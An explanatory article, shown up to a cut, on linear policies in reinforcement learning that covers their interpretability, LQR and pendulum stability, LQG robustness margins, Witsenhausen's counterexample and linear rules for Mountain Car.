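# Linear policies in reinforcement learning: why they can be read, which control tasks they solve and where they fail

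## What a linear policy is and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state, where the cycle starts again. A full run of these repeated cycles is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in it is the return. The policy is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into actions, and training searches for a policy with a high return. Today the policy is usually a deep neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can work out how it chooses actions by reading those numbers. A linear policy, which is about the simplest alternative, multiplies each observed quantity by a fixed number and adds up the results.

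*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces these terms using the example of managing type 1 diabetes. The state is information about the patient, such as glucose, diet and exercise. The action is the amount of insulin to inject, and the reward is positive when blood sugar is in the healthy range and negative otherwise. An injection also changes the readings over the following hours, so later states depend on the agent's earlier actions.

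A linear policy for this task might look like this (the numbers are invented for illustration and are not medical advice):

dose = 0.5 × glucose + 0.1 × carbohydrate − 0.02 × exercise − 3

Here glucose is in millimoles per litre, carbohydrate is in grams for the coming meal, exercise is in minutes and the dose is in units of insulin. For a reading of 10, a meal of 60 grams and half an hour of exercise, the dose is 5 + 6 − 0.6 − 3 = 7.4 units. For a reading of 4, no meal and an hour of exercise, the sum is −2.2, but the dose is zero because a pump cannot remove insulin. The formula does not state a target glucose level, but with no meal and no exercise the dose falls to zero at 6, so 6 is in effect the target.

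### The general form

Written for any number of inputs and outputs, the rule is

u = Kx + b

where x is the list of n observed quantities, u is the list of p action components, K is a table of p × n coefficients and b is a list of p constants. Control engineers call the coefficients gains. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, leave out the constant in the simplest version of their method, so that the whole agent is one matrix acting on the current state.

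Real motors and pumps have limits, so the agent has to clip u to the permitted range, which is called saturation. If the agent instead chooses from a few discrete actions, such as push left or push right, each action has its own row of K and its own constant. The agent computes a score for each action and takes the one with the highest score. With two actions, it pushes right whenever (k_right − k_left)·x + (b_right − b_left) is positive, so a single flat boundary separates the states where it pushes right from those where it pushes left. With more actions there are more boundaries, but if an action has the highest score at two states, it also has the highest score at every state on the line between them.

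Neither clipping nor picking the highest score is a linear operation, so "linear" refers to the computation before that last step. *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (Wabartha and Pineau, 2024) compares this convention to the way statisticians read a logistic regression.

A deep network also computes weighted sums, but in layers, and it passes each sum through a function that bends or curves before the next layer uses it. Without these functions, two layers would give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to a single linear rule with different coefficients. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, trains both kinds of policy to balance a pole on a cart. The linear policy has 8 coefficients. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units, and counting its connections and constants gives 17,410 numbers. The effect of any one of them on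 the action depends on the others, in a way that changes with the input.

### Measured quantities and computed features

A feature is any quantity the policy takes as input. It may come straight from a sensor, or a designer may compute it from the measurements. Santana gives the example of an agent that has to reach a target. The state holds the agent's position, and a useful feature is the distance to the target. Distance is not a linear function of position, so a policy that is linear in distance can do things that a policy linear in position cannot.

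Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, therefore reserve the term for policies that are linear in the state. They write that policies linear in computed features may perform better, but that transforming the state makes them harder to understand. A typical deep network is the extreme case, because its last layer is a linear rule applied to whatever the earlier layers have computed. If those quantities count as features, the whole network counts as a "linear policy", even though the earlier layers are as complex as before. So a result about a linear policy means little unless the reader knows what the inputs were and who or what computed them.

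Some transformations of the measurements leave a linear policy readable. A person can picture distance to a target, for example. Rescaling interferes even less, because the result is still an ordinary linear policy in the raw measurements. If the policy subtracts from each measurement its average μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a matrix M, its output is M((x − μ)/σ), with the division taken entry by entry. This equals Kx + b, where each column of K is the corresponding column of M divided by the matching σ, and b = −Kμ.

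### Whether a good policy exists and whether training finds it

Expressivity is the range of behaviours a policy can produce across all settings of its coefficients. Learnability is whether a given training method finds a good setting when one exists. Experiments tend to mix the two, because researchers usually train a linear policy and record its return. A high return shows that a good setting exists and that the method found it, but when the return is low, the experimenter cannot tell whether no good setting exists or the method failed to find one.

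In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) tested whether good policies exist without using any learning to find them. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights for a network with no hidden layers, which is equivalent to a linear model, and ran each set for 20 episodes of CartPole, the standard simulated version of the pole on a cart, without adjusting the weights in response to the scores. Over 3% of these policies averaged above 195 out of a possible 200, the mark that counts as solving the task, so good linear policies for CartPole exist and are not rare. If all 10,000 had failed, that would not have shown that no good policy exists, because the draws could have missed it. This limitation is worse for policies with hundreds of coefficients, where random draws miss almost all of the space.

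A search can fail to find a good linear policy even when one exists. The first version of Mania and colleagues' search method could not train a linear policy for a simulated humanoid robot. A later version, which normalised the measurements as just described, found linear policies with average returns above 11,500, at the time the highest in the literature. Apart from a constant term, normalisation adds nothing to the set of available policies and mainly changes how the search moves through them. Anyone who had seen only the failed attempt might well have concluded that a humanoid needs a neural network. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that earlier researchers had shown linear feedback was sufficient for these simulated robots, which left open whether simple random search could find it.

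Showing that no good linear policy exists requires an argument about the task itself. A basic one uses the fact that a linear rule's action at the midpoint between two states, before clipping, is the average of its actions at those two states. If every successful policy must push left at both states and right at the midpoint, no linear policy can succeed, however long it is trained. It is difficult to show that every successful policy must do this, because most tasks can be solved in more than one way. Rudin and colleagues list as an open problem finding a simple test that a modeller could use, before any search begins, to determine whether an interpretable policy as good as the black box exists.

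### What "interpretable" means

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that they used the word for several distinct ideas, often without saying which. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports that interpretability still has no clear definition for policies. Researchers do share the notion of simulatability, which is roughly whether a person could take the inputs and the parameters and work through the calculation by hand in reasonable time.

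Understanding a policy means being able to work out its action in a given state and to read through the entire rule, as Kohler and colleagues spell out. In a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, the first can be much easier than the second. A tree with a thousand branches may need only ten questions to reach an action, yet few people would read all of it. In a linear policy the two take nearly the same effort, because every coefficient enters into every decision. The insulin rule has only four numbers, so either takes a few seconds. A robot with 100 sensors and 10 motors needs 1,000 coefficients, and at that size a linear policy mostly loses its advantage in readability. Lipton concludes that a sufficiently large linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and Akrour and colleagues have similar doubts about linear policies with many inputs, especially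 when few of the coefficients are zero. Even small linear rules are not the easiest policies to read, since user studies have tended to favour decision trees.

A separate idea, which Lipton calls decomposability, is that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this definition and counts linear models as meeting it, on the grounds that the sign and size of each weight directly indicate a feature's contribution. This is right about the sign, but the size depends on the units. If glucose is measured in milligrams per decilitre, as in American clinics, the coefficient of 0.5 becomes about 0.028, but the doses don't change. A fairer comparison multiplies each coefficient by how much its input typically varies. If glucose varies by 3 and meals by 30 grams, glucose moves the dose by 1.5 units and food by 3, although food's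 coefficient is one-fifth the size.

The coefficient on one measurement in a policy may also change sign when a related measurement is added. Lipton gives the example of vaccination, whose association with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

Wabartha and Pineau name three properties that make linear policies attractive: the coefficients summarise the whole policy, each coefficient gives the influence of one feature, and the same explanation holds for all inputs. The third is the most unusual. In the insulin rule, ten more grams of carbohydrate add one unit of insulin whatever the glucose level or recent exercise, as long as the dose stays within its limits. Deep networks, by contrast, are often explained with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, and Lipton warns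 that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

That sentence can be short because each unit of an input always has the same effect, but this also limits what the policy can do. Suppose a patient needs more insulin per gram of food on days without exercise. No setting of the four numbers can provide it, because the rule gives the same amount of insulin per gram of food whether or not the patient exercises.

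Predicting the effects of a policy's actions requires analyzing the closed loop, meaning the policy and the system it acts on together. A reader who can compute every dose still cannot tell from K and b alone whether the patient's glucose will settle or swing up and down all day, because that depends on the body as much as on the policy.

### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field, that make it easier for people to understand. Restricting a policy to the form Kx + b is one such constraint, and it lets the reader inspect the policy itself. The alternative is to train an unrestricted network and explain it afterwards, with a saliency map, a written account or a simpler model that imitates it. Lipton sees an advantage in this approach because it explains the network without reducing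 its performance. But the explanation may be wrong. Rudin and colleagues cite COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. In their account, the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to the formula, found that race was important in the approximation, and mistakenly inferred that race was important in COMPAS itself.

When one policy imitates another, the gap between them tends to widen. A small difference in one action leads to a slightly different state, where the next difference arises, and Akrour and colleagues note that these errors compound quadratically with the length of the task. They add that a simple policy may need a different strategy from the network's, such as crawling instead of running, which it will not discover by imitating the network.

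Distillation, which fits a simple policy to the actions of a trained complex one, can fall on either side of this distinction. If the engineer deploys the simple policy, its coefficients determine the agent's actions, so it is readable by construction even though it was copied from a complex policy. If the complex policy still controls the agent and the simple one is only used to explain it, the explanation is an approximation, and the reader has to check how closely the two policies match.

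### The claim

In their abstract, Wabartha and Pineau state the common view that a linear policy makes the reasons for each of its actions clear, but that hard tasks are beyond such policies because of their "reduced expressivity". They argue instead for policies made of several linear pieces. In the main text they make the milder claim that linear policies have done well on certain benchmarks but that their flexibility is "generally not sufficient" for more complex tasks, citing early work on Atari games. Santana's textbook calls linear policies "mainly of educational interest", because complex problems require a non-linear dependence on the features. Yet in the same chapter, a linear policy with 8 coefficients that chooses its highest-scoring action consistently reaches the maximum score of 500 on the pole-balancing task.

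The general form of the claim warrants some caution. Rudin and colleagues find no evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy in machine learning generally, though their evidence comes mostly from prediction problems, and in 2021 they knew of no general method that made deep reinforcement learning both interpretable and strong. The claim also depends on what "hard" means. If a hard task is defined as one on which linear policies fail, the claim is true by definition. Testing it requires fixing the task and the inputs before asking what a linear rule can do with them.

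## Balancing a pole: where a linear policy is optimal and can be checked

The strongest case for linear policies is balancing a pole on its end. A simple equation describes the pole's motion near the upright position, so a reader can not only compute the policy's next action but also check, with a few lines of algebra, whether the pole will stay up.

Let θ be the pole's angle from the vertical, in radians. For a weight on top of a light rod one metre long, with a motor at the pivot below, the angular acceleration near upright is roughly

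θ″ = 10θ + u

The 10 is the strength of gravity divided by the length of the rod, and u is the acceleration that the motor adds. With the motor off, any tilt makes the pole accelerate away from the vertical, and the tilt soon doubles every 0.22 seconds. The linear policy is

u = −k₁θ − k₂θ′

where θ′ is the angular speed. It needs no constant, because the motor should do nothing when the pole stands still and upright.

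### Checking stability by hand

Putting the policy into the equation of motion gives the closed loop:

θ″ + k₂θ′ + (k₁ − 10)θ = 0

Equations of this kind have solutions that change like e^(st), and substituting one of these leaves a quadratic equation for s:

s² + k₂s + (k₁ − 10) = 0

The closed loop is stable if both roots have negative real parts, because every motion then dies away. If either root has a positive real part, the matching motion grows and the pole falls. The roots add up to −k₂ and multiply to k₁ − 10. Two real roots are both negative exactly when their sum is negative and their product is positive. Two complex roots share the real part −k₂/2, and their product is always positive. In either case, the loop is stable exactly when k₁ is greater than 10 and k₂ is greater than 0.

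With k₁ = 19 and k₂ = 6, the quadratic becomes s² + 6s + 9 = (s + 3)², so both roots are −3. A pole that starts at rest, 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from the vertical, follows θ = 0.1(1 + 3t)e^(−3t). The tilt is 0.02 radians after one second and below 0.002 after two, and the pole never swings past the vertical.

Each coefficient has a physical meaning. The first 10 units of k₁ cancel gravity, and the other 9 act like a spring that pulls the pole upright. If k₁ were 8, the pole would fall for any k₂. k₂ acts like friction. With k₂ = 0 the pole would swing from side to side forever, and with k₂ = 2 it would pass the vertical several times before settling. With k₂ = 10 the roots would be −1 and −9, and the pole would return slowly. The value 6 is the smallest that prevents overshoot when k₁ is 19.

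The same test shows how much model error the policy can tolerate. If a worn motor delivers only a fraction m of each command, the coefficients become 19m and 6m. The pole stays up as long as 19m is greater than 10, so the motor can lose 47% of its strength before the policy fails.

### Why the size of a coefficient needs units

The coefficients 19 and 6 depend on the units, as in the insulin rule, so their ratio does not show that angle matters about three times as much as speed. The unit of k₁ is "per second squared" and that of k₂ is "per second". If an engineer measures time in tenths of a second, the same policy has k₁ = 0.19 and k₂ = 0.6, and the coefficient on speed is now larger. The threshold for k₁ also changes, from 10 to 0.1, so the pole behaves exactly as before.

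Some ratios do not depend on the units, such as k₁ divided by its threshold of 10, which is 1.9 here. Another is the damping ratio, k₂/(2√(k₁ − 10)), which is 1 here, the border between overshooting and returning slowly. Both ratios use the number 10, which is a property of the pendulum and is not in the policy.

Units also affect training. Mania and colleagues imagine one measurement that ranges from 90 to 100 and another that ranges from −1 to 1. Adding 0.1 to the coefficient on the first changes the action by between 9 and 10, but adding 0.1 to the coefficient on the second changes it by at most 0.1. A search that changes all coefficients by similar amounts will therefore change the action a lot through the first measurement and very little through the second, so Mania and colleagues rescale the inputs.

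### The linear quadratic regulator

Infinitely many pairs of coefficients keep the pole up, and choosing the best pair requires a cost. The standard formulation is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, write the dynamics as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ

and the cost as the sum over all time steps of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix A describes how the state changes when nobody acts, and B describes the effect of the actions. Q sets the price of being away from the target and R sets the price of effort. Provided that some policy has a finite cost, the optimal policy is u = −Kx, with

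K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

where P solves the Riccati equation:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The quantity xᵀPx is the total future cost from state x under the best policy.

A one-dimensional example shows where these formulas come from. Let the state follow xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + uₜ, so that it grows by half at each step if nobody acts, and let each step cost 0.5x² + u². Suppose the best achievable cost from the next state onward is p times the square of that state. The agent then has to choose u to minimise

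0.5x² + u² + p(1.5x + u)²

For a given x this is a parabola in u. Its derivative, 2u + 2p(1.5x + u), is zero at u = −[1.5p/(1 + p)]x. The lowest point of the parabola moves in proportion to x, so the best action is a fixed multiple of the state. Putting this action back into the expression gives a cost that is again a multiple of x², with the new multiple

0.5 + 2.25p/(1 + p)

So if the future cost is quadratic at one step, it is also quadratic at the step before. The value of p is 0.5 at the end of the task, then 1.25, 1.75, 1.93 and 1.98 at successively earlier steps, and it settles at 2. The coefficient on the state is 0.5 for the last action, then 0.83, 0.95 and 0.99 for earlier ones, and it settles at 1. One fixed coefficient is therefore enough for a long task, and the optimal policy is u = −x, which halves the state at every step.

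Starting from x = 4, this policy has a total cost of 24 + 6 + 1.5 + … = 32, or 2 × 4². A coefficient of 1.5 would bring the state to zero in a single step, at a cost of 44. A coefficient of 0.6 uses less effort at first, but the state shrinks more slowly and the total cost is about 72.

The derivation let the agent choose any u at each state, and the best choice turned out to be proportional to x. A deep network of any size therefore cannot achieve a lower cost on this problem. Random disturbances with an average of zero add a fixed amount to the cost but do not change the best action, as *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* points out.

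The pendulum has a similar solution in continuous time. If the cost at each moment is q₁θ² + q₂θ′² + u², the optimal coefficients are

k₁ = 10 + √(100 + q₁) and k₂ = √(2k₁ + q₂)

With q₁ = 44 and q₂ = 5, the optimal policy has k₁ = 22 and k₂ = 7, and the roots are −3 and −4. Since q₁ cannot be negative, the optimal k₁ is never below 20. The hand-picked policy with k₁ = 19 is stable and well behaved, but no cost function of this form makes it optimal. A reader who knows the dynamics can also work backwards from an optimal policy to the weights its designer put on error and effort.

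"Optimal" here means optimal for the chosen cost. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* notes that engineers are usually given the dynamics but choose the cost themselves, and it recommends quadratic costs partly because they make the problem easier to solve. The theorem does not cover a different objective, such as never letting the pole tilt more than 5 degrees.

### Linearisation and its range

The real pendulum obeys θ″ = 10 sin θ + u. Replacing sin θ with θ linearises this equation, meaning that it replaces a curved function with its tangent line at a chosen point. For a system with many states, the entries of A and B are the derivatives of the dynamics at the balance point. Fazel and colleagues describe it as common practice to linearise the dynamics and approximate the cost by a quadratic.

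The approximation is very good for small tilts. At 0.1 radians, θ exceeds sin θ by less than 0.2%. At 0.5 radians (29 degrees) the gap is 4%, and at 1 radian it is 19%. For the hanging pole, where θ is π, the linear model predicts an acceleration of 31, but the true value is zero. Close to upright, the error shrinks with the cube of the angle, while the terms in the closed loop shrink only in proportion to it. A policy with both roots safely negative in the linear model therefore also stabilises the real pole from small enough tilts, though the algebra alone does not show how small they must be.

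The linear model's error helps here. Gravity is weaker than the model predicts, and with an unlimited motor the policy with coefficients 19 and 6 would bring the pole back from any angle. The motor's limit matters more. If the motor can add at most 2 radians per second squared, the policy reaches that limit at a tilt of 0.105 radians, and saturation clips its commands beyond that. At about 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees, gravity accelerates the pole as much as the motor can. A pole at rest beyond that angle will fall further under any policy, linear or not, and raising it requires a swing-up manoeuvre.

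A smooth neural network that balances the pole is also nearly linear close to upright, so an engineer can compute its derivatives there and check the same two roots. The network therefore adds little to what a linear policy does near the balance point, and any advantage must come from how it acts further away.

The restriction to small deviations matters more in some applications than in others. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* argues that many systems are close to linear over the range in which people operate them, and that engineers put enormous effort into making them so.

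### Finding the coefficients without knowing the dynamics

For LQR, then, a good linear policy exists. Whether training finds it is a separate matter, because a learning agent usually does not know A and B. Mania and colleagues tested this on an unstable system with three states and three actions, which an earlier paper by Dean and colleagues had introduced as a challenge:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
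| next x₁ | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| next x₂ | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| next x₃ | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Each action adds directly to one state, and the objective weights squared effort 1,000 times as heavily as squared error. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* presents the same system as an idealised data centre with three heat sources, which warm up under load, pass some heat to their neighbours and have one cooling device each. Without control, the fastest-growing pattern of temperatures grows by 2.4% per step and doubles in about 29 steps.

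Solving the Riccati equation for these numbers gives a policy of nine coefficients, in which each cooler pushes against the temperatures with these strengths:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooler 1 | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| cooler 2 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| cooler 3 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.044 |

All three temperatures have the same units, so here a reader can compare the coefficients directly. Each cooler responds mainly to its own heat source, about a third as strongly to an adjacent one, and hardly at all to the source at the far end.

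Mania and colleagues ran 100 trials of their random search, which tries small random changes to the coefficients and moves in the directions that raise the return. It found nearly optimal coefficients without being given the dynamics. They compared it with the "nominal" method, which applies random actions, estimates A and B from the results by least squares, and solves the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact. The nominal method needed orders of magnitude less data than random search.

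One reason is that random search gets less information from each time step than a method that estimates the matrices A and B. These matrices contain 18 unknown numbers here, and each step gives three equations, one for each state variable. Without noise, six well-chosen steps would be enough to find all 18. Random search compares sets of coefficients using only a single number from each episode, its return. Rescaling the inputs was also impractical here, because the state variables grow exponentially under a bad policy and ruin the running averages used for rescaling.

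The nominal method can fail when its estimated model is slightly wrong. The diagonal entries of A are 1.01, so underestimating one by just over 1% can make an unstable heat source look stable. The policy computed from the Riccati equation then cools that source too little. In experiments reported in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, nominal control frequently produced policies that failed to stabilise this system. A robust version, which estimates how wrong the model might be and plans for the worst case within that range, did much better. The survey adds that nominal control seems to work well in industrial practice, and that nobody has found reasonable assumptions that explain why.

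The gap between the methods was just as wide on an easier system. In his survey, Benjamin Recht used a force to push a unit mass along a line, a task whose policy needs only two coefficients. The nominal method found a nearly optimal policy from one simulation of 10 steps. Policy gradient, the basis of many deep reinforcement learning methods, needed thousands of times as many samples, and Recht could not get it to converge without two standard additions to the algorithm. So a reinforcement learning method may need a lot of data even when the task doesn't need a complicated policy.

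### What is proved about policy gradients

A policy gradient method estimates how the cost changes with each coefficient and adjusts the coefficients to lower the cost. Such methods can get stuck at a local minimum that is not the lowest one. A convex, or bowl-shaped, cost would rule this out, but the LQR cost is not convex. Fazel and colleagues show that with three or more states there are problems where two tables of coefficients have finite cost, but their average fails to stabilise the system and has infinite cost.

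They prove that gradient descent reaches the best policy anyway. The main step is a property called gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²

Here C(K) is the cost of policy K, K* is the optimal policy, ∇C(K) is the slope of the cost, and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. If the slope is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the policy must be optimal, and a search cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum.

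In the one-dimensional example, the cost of the policy u = −kx, per unit of squared starting state, is

C(k) = (0.5 + k²)/(1 − (1.5 − k)²)

for k between 0.5 and 2.5. It rises to infinity at both ends, and its only flat point in between is at k = 1, the optimal coefficient. Outside this range the cost is infinite everywhere, so the slope gives no guidance. For this reason the theorem requires a starting policy that already stabilises the system. It also requires starting states that vary in every direction, since otherwise some coefficients might never affect the cost.

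Under these conditions, Fazel and colleagues also prove convergence when the agent does not know A and B and has to estimate slopes from simulated episodes. The amount of data needed grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the relevant properties of the problem. This is still compatible with the thousandfold disadvantage that Recht measured.

*Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the convergence result to systems that are close to linear-quadratic. Incomplete information about the state is harder to handle because gradient domination can fail. Researchers are still working out when it holds, for example in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025).

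### When the agent has to estimate the state

The LQR policy needs an exact reading of every state variable. If the sensors are noisy or measure only some of the variables, the agent has to estimate the state. When the noise follows a bell curve, this is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. The solution applies the LQR coefficients to the estimate from a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the model and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The estimate is a weighted sum of the measurements so far, so the optimal policy is still linear, but it uses the whole history of measurements instead of only the latest one.

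With exact readings, LQR policies have a guaranteed safety margin. In continuous time, an engineer can multiply all the coefficients by any number above one half and the closed loop stays stable. The pendulum shows why this is plausible, since the optimal k₁ is always at least 20 and the pole needs only 10. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that there is no guaranteed margin when the policy uses estimated states.

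Doyle proved this with a small example. It has two unstable states, a motor that acts on one of them, a noisy sensor that measures the other, and a disturbance that pushes both at once. Suppose the penalty on error, q, and the strength of the disturbance, σ, are both 96. With exact readings, the optimal policy works with any motor above one-sixth of the assumed strength, with no upper limit. With the Kalman filter, the closed loop becomes unstable if the motor is 0.7% stronger than the model assumes. No choice of q and σ allows an excess of more than 6.25%, and the tolerance shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow.

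The rule is linear and optimal, but no real motor matches its model that closely. The problem appears only when the designer writes down the closed loop with the filter included and varies the motor's strength. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design individually. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which gives up some optimality for robustness. The example is this severe partly because its disturbance is unusual. If the designer instead assumes that a very strong disturbance enters through the motor alone, the filter recovers nearly the full LQR margin.

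### When a nonlinear rule beats every linear one

Control theorists once conjectured that linear rules were optimal for every system with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) disproved this with a two-step problem.

A number x₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller measures x₀ exactly and adds a correction u₁, which incurs a penalty of k²u₁². The second controller measures the corrected number, x₁ = x₀ + u₁, with added noise of standard deviation 1. It then subtracts its own correction u₂, which carries no penalty, but the remainder incurs a penalty of (x₁ − u₂)².

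Researchers usually study the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller does nothing, the second must estimate x₁ from a noisy measurement, and the average cost is 25/26, or about 0.962. If the first cancels x₀ completely, the cost is k²σ² = 0.04 × 25 = 1. Witsenhausen's formula for the best linear pair of rules gives exactly 0.96, so the best linear pair barely improves on doing nothing at the first step.

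His nonlinear rule moves every positive x₀ to +5 and every negative x₀ to −5, which adds about 0.404 to the average cost. The second controller then only has to distinguish +5 from −5 through noise of size 1. It does this almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the cost. Rules with more levels lower the cost further. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) lists a neural network solution from earlier work with a cost of 0.1735 and another solution with a cost of 0.1673. Mitter and Sahai showed that for some parameters the best linear cost exceeds the nonlinear one by an arbitrarily large factor, as recounted in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026).

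The nonlinear rule performs better because the first action also gives the second controller information about the state. The first controller rounds the state to one of two values, which the second can easily tell apart. A linear rule can only stretch or shrink x₀, which does not create gaps between the possible values.

This does not affect the LQR and LQG theorems, because they assume a single controller that remembers everything it has seen and so does not need to send itself messages. Witsenhausen names two common situations in which that assumption fails. Several separate stations may control the same system, as in air traffic, or a controller may have limited memory. His extreme case of limited memory is a controller that reacts only to its latest measurement, as a policy of the form Kx + b does. The LQR theorem still applies to such a policy if x contains the full state, because memory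 would add nothing. But if x is a set of sensor readings that leaves out part of the state, the theorem does not show that a linear rule is the best memoryless one.

The failure also depends on the form of the cost. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, Bansal and Basar studied a family of two-step problems that includes Witsenhausen's and proved that linear rules are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost does contain one, because expanding (x₁ − u₂)² gives the term −2u₁u₂. In *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, Rotkowitz (2006) kept the system but showed that linear rules are optimal if the average cost is replaced with an induced norm, which measures the worst-case amplification from disturbances to errors.

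Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when linear rules are optimal in the original problem. By their formula, linear rules are optimal for every positive k when σ is at most ½. For larger σ, k has to exceed a threshold that rises towards 2. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, far above the usual k of 0.2. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* contradicts this formula by treating k = 1 and σ = 5 as a case where linear rules are optimal. But its numerical method searches for pairs of rules in which each is the best response to the other, and such a pair may not be the best overall. Lu and Li's preprint dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proof.

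Their result also bears on whether anyone could read the optimal nonlinear rule. They prove that, below the threshold, no exactly optimal rule for the first controller belongs to a broad class of "tame" functions, which includes polynomials and every piecewise-linear rule with finitely many pieces. They do not claim that tame rules must perform noticeably worse, and Witsenhausen's two-level rule, which can be stated in one sentence, has less than half the cost of the best linear rule.

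## Mountain Car: a linear policy read line by line

In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley to a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car first has to back up the opposite slope and gain speed on the way down. Unlike the pole, the car has no balance point to stay near, so the theory of the linear quadratic regulator doesn't help. Linear policies solve the task anyway, and with two measurements and three actions, the whole policy is short enough to check by hand.

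Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the documentation page from a widely used library of test tasks, gives the motion at each step as

next speed = speed + 0.001 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

next position = position + next speed

The push is −1 (left), 0 (coast) or +1 (right). The bottom of the valley is at −0.52, the flag is at 0.5, and a wall at −1.2 sets the car's velocity to zero when the car hits it. The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends after 200 steps, so a car that never reaches the flag has a return of −200.

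### Why pushing with the motion is enough

The car's energy, per unit of mass, is

E = ½ × speed² + (0.0025/3) × sin(3 × position)

where the first term is energy of motion and the second is energy of height. Gravity only converts one into the other. Differentiating E and substituting the equation of motion cancels the gravity terms, which leaves

rate of change of E = 0.001 × push × speed

This is positive whenever the push and the speed have the same sign. A car that always pushes in its direction of travel therefore gains 0.001 units of energy for each unit of distance, whichever way it is going. (The derivation treats time as continuous. The simulator's steps add small errors.)

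Climbing from −0.5 to the flag takes 0.00166 units of energy. Driving straight there adds only 0.001, so the car stalls at about −0.27. If it then pushes left as it rolls back, it climbs to about −1.17 on the other side, and the next run to the right carries it past the flag. Hitting the left wall stops the car, but from rest anywhere left of about −0.85 it can reach the flag in one run at full power. The episode ends at the flag, so the car only has to gain enough energy to get there and doesn't have to stop at the top.

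The rule is a linear policy that chooses the action with the highest score. The scores are −velocity for pushing left, 0 for coasting and +velocity for pushing right. Position has a coefficient of zero in all three.

The right action at −0.5 is sometimes towards the flag and sometimes away from it, which makes the task look nonlinear. A policy whose only input is position cannot distinguish the two cases, however large its network. A push that depends only on position acts like a change in the shape of the hills, so a car that starts from rest at −0.5 and swings left returns to −0.5 without having gained any speed. Adding velocity as an input makes the task solvable, and the policy then needs only one coefficient.

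Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, found this rule automatically with a method that evolves short formulas and scores them on a simulation learned from recorded data. The simplest formula it produced for Mountain Car, action = speed, got the car to the top. Slightly longer formulas got there faster, with a median penalty of 41.8 against 41.0 for a neural network. Those formulas had a complexity of 5 or more, based on a count of their symbols, while the network would have scored 1,581.

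Pushing with the motion is not optimal, although *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it the optimal solution. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, ran this rule for 1,024 episodes, and the car reached the flag in every one. Its average return over 100 episodes was −119.5, short of the −110 that usually counts as solving the task. Kundu was testing whether the language model Claude Opus 5.5 could write the weights of small networks without training them. One of the model's networks added a position term to the speed rule and averaged −110.1. Another added a band of states in which the car brakes and averaged −103.7, while still agreeing with the speed rule in 95% of the states it visited. *BASIL* (2025) reports −88.7 for five if-then rules, the first of which is to push right when the speed is positive.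 It used different test episodes, so its figure is not strictly comparable with Kundu's.

The same experiments show that training can fail to find a good policy even when the network can represent one. Kundu trained networks with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5 million steps, and their return was −200 at every checkpoint. An agent that never reaches the flag gets the same return whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. When Kundu rewarded progress to the right instead, the network learned to push right at every step and never reached the flag in 1,024 episodes. Claude then changed 1.5% of that network's weights so that the sign of the speed decided the action, and the success rate rose to 100%.

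### Reading nine coefficients

Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for Mountain Car to show how they write policies out as code. They fit their linear policies by regression to the actions of trained networks. The agent takes the action with the highest of these three scores:

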